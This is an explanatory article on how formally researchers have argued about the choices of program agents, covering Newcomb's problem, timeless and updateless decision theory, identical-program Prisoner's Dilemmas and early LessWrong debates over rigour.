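# Formal proof and precise informal argument about an AI agent's own decision procedure

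## What is the difference between a formal proof and a precise informal argument about an agent's choice?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Philosophers and economists usually think of the agent as a person or a firm. Since about 2009, a smaller group of researchers, many of them writing on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, has worked with agents that are computer programs. They ask what a program with known code will choose in a given situation, and whether that choice is right. These claims look mathematical, but the arguments for them range from proofs a machine could check to a paragraph of careful English, and researchers have disagreed about how much formality the subject needs.

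### An agent that is a program

A decision procedure is the algorithm an agent uses to turn what it knows and wants into a choice. In the simplest model, the agent is just this algorithm. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) wrote this model as two short programs. The first, agent(), returns a number that stands for an action. The second, world(), calls agent() and returns a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the agent. Both programs are deterministic, meaning they give the same result on every run, and agent() can read the source code of both.

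In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many of them searched their opponent's code for a string that on its own would mean "I will cooperate with you", and cooperated if they found it. Filan conceded that this does not quite make sense. A program can contain such a string and still defect, so predicting what it will do requires an argument about its behaviour.

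The choice of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact. "This program returns 1" is true or false in the same way as "2,147,483,647 is prime", and no later event can change it. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, stressed how odd it is that an agent is supposed to control a program that takes no inputs and whose code already determines its output. But Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that a reasoner can know the laws of logic and a program's full source code without knowing what the program outputs. The reasoner still has to do the computation, and an agent considering its own code makes its choice by doing that computation.

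The program will select exactly one action, so it is unclear what it means to ask what "would happen" if it selected another. People rarely notice this problem when they make choices. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace it to the agent's place inside its world. An agent outside the world could act on it and observe the result, but when the agent is one part of the world acting on another, it is unclear how to formalize choosing at all.

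### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

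| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its act would cause. The act cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone, whatever that box contains. The agent should therefore take both.

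Under evidential decision theory, an agent should weigh each outcome by its probability given the act. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent should take one.

In Slepnev's version of the problem, world() calls agent() twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to pay out. The "prediction" is another run of the same code, so it cannot be wrong, and two of the four cells in the table are impossible. The two theories disagree about whether that impossibility should matter to the agent.

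### Systems, proofs and conditionals

A formal system is a fixed language with axioms and rules of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, there must be a mechanical method for deciding whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step uses a rule correctly. A machine can therefore decide whether any finite list of formulas is a formal proof in that system. Peano arithmetic, the usual system for the whole numbers, is enough for most purposes here because logicians can encode statements about programs as statements about numbers.

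A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters because an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then by a theorem of Gödel's the enlarged system is also consistent, but it proves a false statement, namely the new axiom.

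The meaning of "if" in formal logic also causes much of the trouble in this subject. When a formal system proves "if P then Q", the "if" is normally the material conditional, which is equivalent to "either not P, or Q" and is therefore true whenever P is false. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, gives the example of Bob, who wants a hot shower and must pick one of two taps. Suppose the left tap runs cold and Bob turns on the right one. The sentence "if the left tap is turned on, hot water will flow" is then true as a material conditional, because nobody turned on the left tap.

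### Three grades of argument

Arguments about agents differ in how much they leave to the reader. A machine-checkable derivation leaves very little, because every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and a short program can confirm this. The reader must still judge whether the axioms are acceptable and whether the formulas express the original question.

Mathematicians usually write proofs in a mix of prose and symbols. They skip steps that a trained reader could fill in, and may not say which formal system would be strong enough to supply those steps. Such proofs can establish results that a given formal system cannot prove. For example, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mathematicians can still establish the consistency of many such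 systems by arguments they generally accept.

A precise informal argument has no formal system behind it, stated or implied, but its terms and steps are definite enough for a reader to identify the one that fails. The boundary between the two kinds of argument is not sharp. When a reader asked whether *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), another post by Slepnev, was the first mathematical expression of previously verbal ideas, the reply was that this is "a question of degree". The post contains two lemmas with prose proofs. Slepnev had written that a certain event would make the agent's formal system inconsistent. A reader called Misha pointed out that it would only make the system unsound, because the system would have proved something false about the agent without necessarily proving the opposite too. Slepnev changed the word. Finding the error required exact meanings for the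 two words but no formal derivation.

### Two identical programs

A small example shows what each kind of argument can do. Two programs, A and B, play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cooperates (C) or defects (D) without communicating, and its only goal is to maximize its own payoff. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

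Suppose A and B are the same deterministic program, run on the same input. The argument from symmetry is that they must make the same choice, so neither can exploit the other. Either both cooperate and A gets 5, or both defect and A gets 1, so A should cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein give nearly the same reasoning with slightly different payoffs, and philosophers have debated versions of it since the 1970s. It also underlies timeless and updateless decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, in which an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its own algorithm wherever that algorithm runs.

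To write the argument as implications, let A() and B() stand for the outputs of the two programs and U() for A's payoff.

1. A() = B(), because the code and the input are the same.
2. By the rules of the game, U() = 5 if both outputs are C, and U() = 1 if both are D.
3. Assume A() = C. Then B() = C by line 1, and U() = 5 by line 2. Hence A() = C → U() = 5.
4. Assume A() = D. Then B() = D by line 1, and U() = 1 by line 2. Hence A() = D → U() = 1.

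The proof as printed is still the informal kind that mathematicians write. Turning it into a derivation in Peano arithmetic would mean writing A, B and U as formulas and filling in each logical step, which is tedious but requires no new ideas.

Writing the argument this way shows that it all depends on line 1, and that small changes to the problem can leave that line unproved or false. If A's input includes the words "you are player one" and B's includes "you are player two", the code is the same but the inputs differ, and equal outputs need a separate proof. If somebody has rewritten B in another programming language, the equality may still hold, but one must first show that the two programs compute the same thing. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Line 1 is then false as a general rule, and neither implication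 follows. One can still compute average payoffs (4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, with the payoffs above), but that calculation uses probabilities and needs its own justification. The phrase "they are the same" in the verbal version does not distinguish between these cases.

The formal version also exposes a gap. The verbal argument ended with "so A should cooperate", but none of the four lines states that conclusion, and it doesn't follow from them. If A and B are both the one-line program "return D", lines 1 to 4 still hold, yet both programs defect. The implications describe the game and the fact that the players match. Concluding that A will cooperate also requires knowing that A's code acts on such implications, and concluding that A should cooperate requires a principle of choice.

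### What the implications leave out

More fundamentally, the formula that a formal proof establishes doesn't record why we accept it. A() has one value. If that value is C, then "A() = D → U() = 1" is true as a material conditional simply because its premise is false. So is "A() = D → U() = 6", and so is the same statement with a payoff of a million. We have a better reason to accept the version with 1, because we can derive it through line 1 without knowing what A does. But that derivation isn't part of the formula, so if we consider only whether the formulas are true, the version with 1 is no better than the others.

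A comment under Slepnev's 2010 post gives an example of an agent that chooses badly even though its beliefs are true. In the example, world() returns 1000 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. The agent believes that action 1 implies a utility of 1 and that action 2 implies a utility of 5. It takes action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than action 1 would have returned. Both beliefs were true, the first because its premise, that the agent takes action 1, was false.

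The agent needed a statement about what would happen if this fixed program returned something that it does not return. Philosophers call such a conditional a counterpossible, because its "if" part is logically impossible. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein remark that we can imagine how cryptography on the Internet would collapse if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve), and we could still imagine this after a proof that P and NP differ. In a purely formal sense, though, anything follows from a falsehood, and they knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that would suit decision theory.

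The old dispute about cooperating with a copy is over whether B's choice can be held fixed while A's varies. The causal reasoner lets p be the chance that B cooperates. Cooperating then yields 5p on average and defecting yields 6p + (1 − p), or 5p + 1, so defecting is better by 1 for every p. This arithmetic is as sound as the argument from symmetry, but it assumes that p stays the same whatever A does. Bonanno makes this assumption an explicit condition in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner’s Dilemma*: when a player supposes that she does something else, she must still consider possible exactly those choices by her opponent that she considered possible before. Defenders of the condition say that it is part of what makes a game simultaneous. Someone who accepts line 1 can reply that, for identical programs, the supposition requires imagining one piece of code returning two answers.

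So proving line 1 does not settle the argument, because the causal reasoner can accept it. The disagreement is about which conditional should guide a choice, and both conditionals can be stated exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly reports that formal work on games between replicas has exposed hidden assumptions about rationality, but that people remain committed to each side.

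### Reasoning about an agent and reasoning as one

Bonanno defends the material conditional on the condition that the chooser regards every available action as one he might take. While Bob is undecided, he considers some situations possible in which he turns the left tap, so "if left, then hot" can be tested against those situations. Several philosophers have made this a condition of deliberating at all. Isaac Levi wrote that "deliberation crowds out prediction". Yet, as Bonanno observes, the standard models of games assume the opposite and treat each player as certain of her own choice. That assumption can suit a theorist describing a finished choice, but a player who is still choosing should not be certain what she will do.

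A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post tried to put all of Newcomb's problem into a few axioms, including one for the agent's own rule: if the implications show that one action yields more than another, the agent does not take the worse one. The reply was that such a rule "can only be assumed 'externally' to the agent". The example of the two identical programs shows why. If we add the rule to the system in which A reasons, lines 3 and 4 give A() ≠ D. Since A() = D is now refuted, "A() = D → U() = 6" follows. Applying the rule again, to 6 for defecting and 5 for cooperating, gives A() ≠ C. The rule looks like a harmless description of a sensible agent, but adding it makes A's reasoning unsound, because the system now proves that A returns neither of its only two possible outputs.

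Someone outside the agent is in a better position, because they can rely on assumptions that the agent cannot prove. Take a proof-based agent, a program that searches for proofs of such implications and acts on the best payoff it finds. In the comments on the same post, one reader argued that this program takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Another asked why the program could not follow the same argument, conclude that it will not take both boxes, and get into this kind of trouble. That reader then realized that the argument assumes the program's formal system is consistent, which the program cannot prove. The second lemma in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, about which utilities the agent's system can prove, similarly holds if the system is sound. We can assume soundness when we reason about the agent, but the system cannot establish it and so cannot prove the lemma.

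## How did the first debates handle the demand for formality?

Slepnev published his model of an agent as a short program in August 2010. A year earlier, LessWrong readers were arguing over two less finished proposals, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). Neither included a formal proof of what any program would choose. Readers wanted to know how to check the proposals, and Yudkowsky and Dai had to say how much they could specify.

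### Yudkowsky's summary of TDT

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) first states timeless decision theory (TDT) as a single instruction: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". An agent following this instruction also chooses as though controlling the output of every other copy and simulation of the same computation. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates the agent or reasons about it, so the agent treats its choice as determining the prediction too. Yudkowsky intended the post as a list of ideas from which a reader with the right background could reconstruct TDT. He thought a full account would take a small book.

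The background to the first debates was mainly Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. To find out what would happen if a variable took a certain value, Pearl cuts the arrows that lead into its node, sets the value, and follows the arrows that lead out. This operation is called surgery. If you force a barometer's needle down, for example, surgery cuts the arrow from air pressure to the needle, so the weather stays the same.

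Yudkowsky argued that such graphs leave out the results of computations. Suppose a calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both about to compute 123 × 456, and you know the exact initial state of each. On the standard reading of a causal graph, once you know all the causes of two events, learning about one should not change what you believe about the other. Yet if you hear that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will conclude that the Venus calculator does too. Some common factor must still be unknown to you. Yudkowsky identified it as the result of the multiplication and gave it its own node, with arrows to both displays. If there were three slightly unreliable calculators, and two showed 56,088 while the third showed 56,086, you would treat the displays as evidence about the node, as you would for any other hidden cause.

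This is a precise informal argument, and a reader can identify its premise, which is that you have not done the multiplication yourself. Someone who had worked out both machines' behaviour from their initial states would have no uncertainty left and would not need the extra node. For everyone else, the ordinary graph leaves out a real dependence.

TDT treats a decision like that multiplication. The agent's graph contains a node for the output of its own decision computation, and the agent performs surgery there. In lightly tidied notation, the agent picks the action A with the largest value of

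Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

where the sum runs over outcomes O and U(O) is the utility of each. The box-arrow marks a counterfactual. The whole P(…) term is the probability that O would follow if surgery set the computation's output to A.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist performs surgery on the physical act of taking the boxes. This leaves the contents of the opaque box fixed, so the theorist takes both boxes. Yudkowsky performs surgery on the computation, which has arrows to both the act and the prediction. Setting its output to "one box" gives $1,000,000, and setting it to "both" gives $1,000. Both theorists can use the same formula and the same kind of graph, and they differ only in which node they perform surgery on.

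So the answer depends on the graph, and Yudkowsky admitted that he could not say in general how to draw one when some computations depend on others, resemble them imperfectly, or reason about them without simulating them. He said causal decision theorists were worse off because they did not explain where their counterfactuals come from. He claimed that TDT, when set up correctly, solves 95% of the problems of this family that he had seen in the literature, but the claim depends heavily on that condition.

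### Wei Dai's algorithm

Wei Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon. He asked the reader to imagine being a program S with access to its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y, every program that calls S on X gets Y, and any routine logically equivalent to S also returns Y on X. Wei Dai treated the physical universe as one of the programs that call S.

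1. S holds a list of programs that it cares about, and a utility function over the ways in which they might run.
2. On receiving X, S considers each possible output Y. For each one, a "mathematical intuition" subroutine assigns probabilities to the ways in which the programs might run if S returned Y.
3. S computes the expected utility of each Y and returns the output with the highest.

Wei Dai's first worked example was counterfactual mugging. Omega, LessWrong's usual name for an extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Wei Dai wrote this as a short Python program in which the agent starts with $100.

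Let g be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S does pay on heads, and r the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and an average of 100 + 10,000g dollars on tails, so its expected value is 50 + 5,000g. Refusing has an expected value of 100 + 5,000r. S should therefore pay if g exceeds r by more than one percentage point. Wei Dai wrote only that the margin must be "sufficiently large", but this threshold follows from the program he printed.

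Everything in this calculation comes from his program except g and r, which the mathematical intuition subroutine has to supply. Wei Dai did not explain how it would do so and listed this as an open problem, along with translating human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He wrote that even the rule of maximizing expected utility under mathematical uncertainty was a temporary placeholder.

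TDT and UDT also handle this example differently. A TDT agent that sees the coin land heads updates on that fact and then gives almost no weight to what Omega would have paid on tails. Yudkowsky confirmed in the comments on his post that such an agent keeps its money under his formula. UDT has no explicit updating step, so S still counts the tails branch when choosing what to do on heads.

### Demands and replies

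Vladimir Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, called Yudkowsky's summary "better than nothing" and began translating it. As he understood the term, a decision theory consists of a verbal procedure for turning a description of a real problem into a formal structure, and a mathematical algorithm that takes this structure and outputs a decision. He could not assess TDT's algorithm until he knew what the structure was. He asked why, if it was one of Pearl's graphs with extra logical arrows, it would never contain a loop.

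Slepnev was told in the *Ingredients* thread that a loop of material implications is harmless. If A implies B, B implies C and C implies A, the three are equivalent and can share one node. Slepnev had been thinking of loops that mix logical and physical arrows, but he wrote that he couldn't produce an example because he didn't fully understand what Yudkowsky meant by logical uncertainty. Another commenter suggested that arrows run only from logical nodes to physical ones. This would rule out the mixed loops, but the commenter was guessing at a rule the theory needed.

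Slepnev also called the post a "not-obviously-formalizable text" and accused several people by name of refusing to formalize. One of them, Wei Dai, asked which part of his own theory was too informal. He agreed that mathematical intuition was a black box, but argued that evidential decision theorists use a prior without explaining where it comes from, and that causal decision theorists do the same with causal probabilities. He called his black box "an unsolved problem, not refusal to formalize". Slepnev replied that Wei Dai's theory was formal enough for him and that he had meant Yudkowsky's. Wei Dai said he had never claimed to understand Yudkowsky's version well enough to formalize it, and he didn't think Nesov or Drescher had either. Slepnev apologized, removed the names and left a note that the charge had been wrong.

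Wei Dai's defence is good but limited. A reader can reason about his algorithm for any values of g and r, just as a reader of ordinary decision theory can reason about any prior. The comparison is imperfect because an ordinary prior has to obey the axioms of probability, and nobody in the thread could offer equivalent rules for a reasoner that has not worked out all the consequences of what it knows.

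Wei Dai wrote that nobody knew how to assign a probability to a statement such as P = NP, or how to calculate the correlation between two agents unless they were identical or provably equivalent. He could not see why Yudkowsky and Nesov talked so confidently about agents exploiting such correlations. Yudkowsky answered that he could argue "pretty forcefully" that logical uncertainty must appear in causal graphs and that people use it all the time to good effect. He had no formal theory of it, but had drawn "a boundary rope around a few simple logical inferences" and attached them to the graphs.

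Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* had already proposed a decision theory, raised a different objection, wondering whether Yudkowsky's formalism just postulates the favoured answer to Newcomb's problem. The dispute is over whether an agent may reason "if I took both boxes, the simulation would too", or must allow that the simulation might not match. Someone who represents the agent and the simulation with one node, and then performs surgery on that node, has already chosen the first answer. Drescher thought the objection would matter more for programs that are only roughly similar, because identical code can't then justify the shared node.

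The calculator example does not answer him. It shows that observing one display is evidence about the other, which a causal decision theorist can accept without letting such evidence guide the choice. Going from a shared node to surgery on that node takes a further premise. Yudkowsky stated one only in passing, that counterfactuals are constructs we may define in whatever way produces a winning decision theory. On that view, the surgery needs no derivation, but it is justified only if TDT wins.

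Drescher's alternative was an agent that also chooses which facts to hold fixed while it compares its actions, and adopts the set of facts that leads to the best result. He soon publicly added a consistency check, because without one the agent could have chosen the wrong action in his own example. He then noted that the check could probably replace a later stage of the algorithm.

### The three-program counterexample

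Within hours of Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai produced a case in which TDT appeared to lose. Yudkowsky had claimed that TDT is reflectively consistent on problems where the agent's algorithm affects the payoff only through the type of decision the agent makes. This means that an agent using TDT would not want to rewrite itself to use something else on those problems.

In Wei Dai's case, Omega hosts a game for three programs. Omega wrote two of them, which both run TDT and cannot modify themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples, so they share no goal. You write the third program, and the two TDT players read its source code. Omega then draws two of the three at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither player knows which opponent it faces. The payoffs are the same as in the example of the two identical programs (5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual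 defection, otherwise 6 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator).

If you submit a program that runs causal decision theory (CDT), it will defect, because defecting is better for it whatever the other player does. A TDT player that is drawn reasons that its opponent is equally likely to be the other TDT player or your program.

- If it cooperates, so does the other TDT player, while your program defects. Its expected payoff is ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5.
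- If it defects, so does the other TDT player, and your program defects as before. Its payoff is 1.

The TDT player therefore cooperates, and your program gets 6 whenever it plays. If you had submitted a TDT program instead, all three would have cooperated and yours would have got 5. So you do better by submitting CDT, even if you run TDT yourself. If you had to play in person and could modify yourself first, you would have a reason to stop running TDT.

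Yudkowsky called it "an interesting dilemma" and replied that it falls outside the class he had specified. The TDT players respond to how your program's decision depends on theirs, not simply to whether it cooperates, so a CDT program and a TDT program face different payoff tables. He had already listed this kind of dependence among his open problems. He also asked what would happen if the TDT players decided to defect whenever they saw a CDT program, to discourage anyone from submitting one.

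| You submit | TDT players | Your program's payoff when it plays | A TDT player's expected payoff when it plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| CDT | cooperate anyway | 6 | 2.5 |
| CDT | defect in response | 1 | 1 |

If the TDT players would follow the last row, you should submit TDT. But once you have submitted CDT, each of them loses 1.5 by following that row. Wei Dai concluded that the game has at least two equilibria and asked how to select between them. Yudkowsky could not say, and another of his open problems was who moves first when agents reason about each other in this way.

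He also argued that a CDT program in this game is like a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. The cardboard may do better than the TDT players, but this does not make it smarter than them, because the real decision to defect belongs to whoever submitted it, and the TDT players could respond to that person's reasoning. One commenter gave an example that this argument doesn't cover, because nobody chose to submit the defector. A child is born into a large population of TDT agents with a random mutation that makes him use CDT. He looks like everyone else, so his neighbours cooperate with him and he defects. The commenter asked what would stop such mutants from spreading.

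Yudkowsky conceded that the incompleteness of his theory about logical ordering was "the real key issue here". He was still answering a version of the example seven years later. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes 99 agents that use logical decision theories, the family that includes TDT and UDT, and a single CDT agent that can defect against all of them. In his counterargument, both kinds of agent find a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, Omega bombed an orphanage if the logical agents' algorithm would lead them to pick up the bill. The CDT agent can take the money without that consequence, while a logical agent that cares about the orphans has to leave it. The CDT agent ends up richer, but the two agents had different options.

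Wei Dai needed only a description of a game and some arithmetic to find a real gap in TDT, which didn't specify what an agent should do when other agents respond to how it decides. But he had to guess what the TDT players would do because there was no algorithm he could run, so Yudkowsky could propose that they might do something else. With a full specification, a reader could have worked out which of the two was wrong about the TDT players.

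In 2026 a commenter explained the counterexample by pointing out that the formal versions of UDT researchers had produced since 2009 were aimed at games in which every player has the same utility function. In those games the players only need to coordinate. The Prisoner's Dilemma isn't such a game, because the players disagree about the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects.

### "Can you try to formalize it?"

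In Wei Dai's second example, three TDT agents play the same game and differ only in their beliefs. A and B each believe that their decisions are perfectly correlated, and all three agents believe that C's decision is correlated with neither of the others. C therefore defects. A and B face the same comparison as before, 2.5 against 1, so they cooperate and C exploits them, an outcome consistent with what all three believed.

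Yudkowsky asked where the agents got such beliefs, and why A and B could not make their decisions depend on C's. Wei Dai answered that, given what A and B believe, doing so would not maximize their expected utility. He asked Yudkowsky to try to formalize his solution, if he had a better one, "and not just make informal arguments". If Yudkowsky had an intuitive solution that he did not yet know how to formalize, Wei Dai would drop the matter and let him work it out.

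Yudkowsky replied that he had no general solution and was "just carrying out the reasoning by hand". He continued that reasoning in the same comment, asking why C would follow such an algorithm if it could see that doing so might lead to mutual defection. He argued that groups of fully rational agents have strong motives to reach an outcome that none of them could improve on without hurting another. Wei Dai found this reasonable but asked how the agents would do it.

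In another comment, Yudkowsky said that under TDT, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma should cooperate if and only if doing so makes its opponent sufficiently more likely to cooperate, given the payoffs. To make "sufficiently" exact, let c be the chance that the opponent cooperates if the agent does, and d the chance if the agent defects. Cooperating yields 5c and defecting yields 1 + 5d, so the agent should cooperate when c exceeds d by more than 0.2. In Wei Dai's first game, c is 0.5 and d is 0, so the agent should cooperate. The verbal rule was therefore exact enough, but it lacked a method for finding c and d. UDT lacks such a method too, and Wei Dai had labelled the gap "mathematical intuition".

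The label proved useful when Wei Dai found a flaw in his own theory. He imagined a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one UDT agent moves first and a second, with more computing power, then replies. If the second agent's mathematical intuition works by simulating the first, it learns the first agent's move for certain. With no uncertainty left, there is no correlation between their moves, so the second agent defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. The second agent's greater computing power thus leaves both with a payoff of 1 instead of 5. Wei Dai could identify the exact problem, which was that his algorithm optimizes the output of S but not the method that the subroutine uses. He had no fix and added the case to what he called a pile of unsolved problems.

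### Wei Dai's test and Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky and Wei Dai returned to the question of standards in December 2009, in the thread *What’s the difference between an real artist and a poseur?* Yudkowsky said he had explained TDT well enough for Wei Dai and some others to grasp it, and that any philosophically competent person who had read the background books could reconstruct it. Wei Dai agreed that he understood it intuitively and had drawn research ideas from it, but he could not try to find flaws in it. He thought a scientific publication should describe an idea in enough detail for a reader to find any flaw it has.

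He supported the test by considering what would happen if TDT were flawed. Someone trying to rebuild it would get stuck before reaching a coherent theory, unless they happened to recreate the same flaw. Once stuck, they couldn't tell whether the mistake was theirs or Yudkowsky's, let alone convince him that it was his. They would give up unless they were highly motivated and trusted him a great deal. Another reader said that he was in exactly this position, and that creating his own decision theory would be easier than checking TDT.

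Yudkowsky answered that he already knew of a couple of flaws, and that his summary should take a reader as far as he had got. The theory had two main formal parts, a formula and a causal network. He had written out the formula, but it contained a black box that he had not finished formalizing. Pearl had already described the causal network in great detail. Yudkowsky could explain in words how to add logical uncertainty to it, but he did not know how to do so to Pearl's standard.

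He could easily have attached Greek symbols to his key concepts, he wrote, as the causal decision theorists had done to make their theory "look much more formalized than it actually was". He refused to do the same, which he regarded as status-seeking and self-deception. He also thought it had kept those theorists from noticing how much work they had left. A commenter in the same discussion insisted that TDT was no decision theory until it had mathematics behind it, but unintentionally helped his case by pasting in a line of code for a differential equation unrelated to decisions, to show how easy it is to post equations online.

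Wei Dai was right about what an author owes a reader, and using symbols is not enough to pass his test. The calculator argument passes without any, because a reader can identify the premise that the multiplication has not yet been done. TDT's formula does much worse, because a reader can follow every symbol and still be unable to tell whether a proposed graph is right. Yudkowsky's warning therefore applies to his own formula, though he openly listed its gaps.

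His answer justified leaving the black box unformalized, but not leaving out the parts he said he could formalize. A few problems worked through from description to graph to answer, which a commenter had asked for in August, would have given readers something to check. UDT meets both men's concerns better, because Wei Dai wrote out the parts he could specify and gave the missing part a name that nobody could mistake for a solution.

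### The 2010 manuscript

The longer account appeared the following year. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) promised "a novel formal foundational treatment" of Newcomb's problem and similar problems, based on what he called timeless decision diagrams. Most of the paper's more than 100 pages give background or defend the approach. According to the table of contents, the section called "The Timeless Decision Procedure" is two pages long.

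One reader got through about 25 pages, then skipped ahead to that section, hoping for a formula. It opened with a long sentence that the reader found confusing, then postponed the formal presentation of the algorithm, which, as far as the reader could tell, never came. The first circulated copy ended with a note that the manuscript had been cut off, followed by a bibliography with a single entry. A later, cleaned-up copy had no such note and a longer bibliography.

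A second reader agreed that the piece had no "semblance of technical rigour" but defended the prose, arguing that the mathematics alone would be almost incoherent and might well be longer. Someone else replied that readers need the prose to know what the symbols mean, but that the mathematics is far clearer in symbols.

The manuscript did contain worked examples, and one shows how much depends on the step that Slepnev had called verbal. In it, Yudkowsky describes a study in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who do not. A second study then finds a gene that makes people both prone to abscesses and inclined to chew gum.

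| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum protects people in both rows, so a TDT agent chews it. The same agent takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, although chewing gum and taking both boxes are each evidence of a bad outcome. It treats the cases differently because their graphs differ. The gene is a cause of the decision, so surgery on the decision doesn't change the gene. The prediction depends on the decision computation, so it does change under surgery. The answer therefore depends largely on how someone has drawn the arrows, and the formula can't help a reader who doubts the answer decide whether those arrows are right.

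The figures also contain a small mistake. If 89% of gum-chewers with the gene die and 8% of those without it do, the overall rate among gum-chewers must lie between those two numbers, so it can't be 90%. The rate among non-chewers can't be 10% either, since it must be at least 11%. The first study's figures are possible only if it covered a different population. The argument doesn't depend on this, but it is the kind of flaw Wei Dai's test is about, and readers can find it because Yudkowsky printed the numbers.

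Another reader was disappointed by the manuscript's lack of rigour and was writing a rival account, based on how compilers simplify programs, in which each method would come with conditions that a user could check. The account also included a problem with no best answer, in which you name a number and receive that number as your utility. A larger number would always have been better, so no decision theory can always give optimal answers, even with unlimited computing power. This proof takes one sentence and needs no formal system. The rest of the account was less well received. The reader summarized it in a few paragraphs that left out the formalization. The reply was that it didn't sound good so far, and the reader had to ask whether that meant wrong or just confused.

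### Working without referees

Nearly all of this took place in comment threads, where criticism was fast and corrections were public. Two informal corrections were decisive. Yudkowsky claimed that an agent always does worse if the others can treat its decision as coming after theirs, and he asked for counterexamples. Readers supplied war, haggling over a price, and rock-paper-scissors, where anyone would rather know the opponent's move first. Later he took the remark that "obviously, everyone plays D" as evidence that agents' decisions are highly correlated. Wei Dai objected that if nobody smoked and nobody got cancer, we would not say that smoking and cancer were correlated, since a correlation requires some variation.

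Participants in the *Ingredients* thread also argued about the lack of referees. One commenter demanded mathematics and peer-reviewed papers, and called the post a vague outline. Nesov thought that ignoring anyone who claims to have solved a problem without writing a paper was a good way to avoid cranks. Yudkowsky replied that people who won't discuss interesting material because it is in a blog post are not taking science seriously. He expected academics to ignore the post, but said he would be proved wrong if a few people of good reputation linked to it and the discussion that followed solved open problems or found real new ones.

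Commenters in the thread found new problems, including Wei Dai's counterexample, but they were much worse at finishing the work. Nobody was responsible for checking the whole theory, and when Wei Dai stopped asking for a formalization, there was no editor to insist on one. A referee might well have asked where the promised algorithm was before the manuscript came out.

Some of the work also moved to a private mailing list, where outsiders could not follow it. Slepnev first emailed that list his model of an agent as two programs. He then reposted it as a comment and expanded it into his August 2010 post, which replaced Wei Dai's unexplained subroutine with a search for proofs.

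## What does a formal proof about an agent's choice look like?

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev described a complete proof-based agent in a few sentences, and a commenter proved what it does in Newcomb's problem. Both are short enough to go through line by line.

### The two programs

In lightly tidied Python, Slepnev's world program is:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
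    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Here box1 is the transparent box and box2 is the opaque one. An agent that returns 1 takes only the opaque box, and an agent that returns 2 takes both.

The agent works as follows.

1. It goes through every string of symbols up to a fixed length N and keeps those that are valid proofs in a chosen formal system, such as Peano arithmetic.
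2. Among these, it picks out the proofs of statements of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U", where A and U are particular numbers.
3. It returns the A that goes with the largest U.

None of these steps refers to boxes or predictors. Slepnev wanted one agent() that would do well in many worlds without knowing which one it would face.

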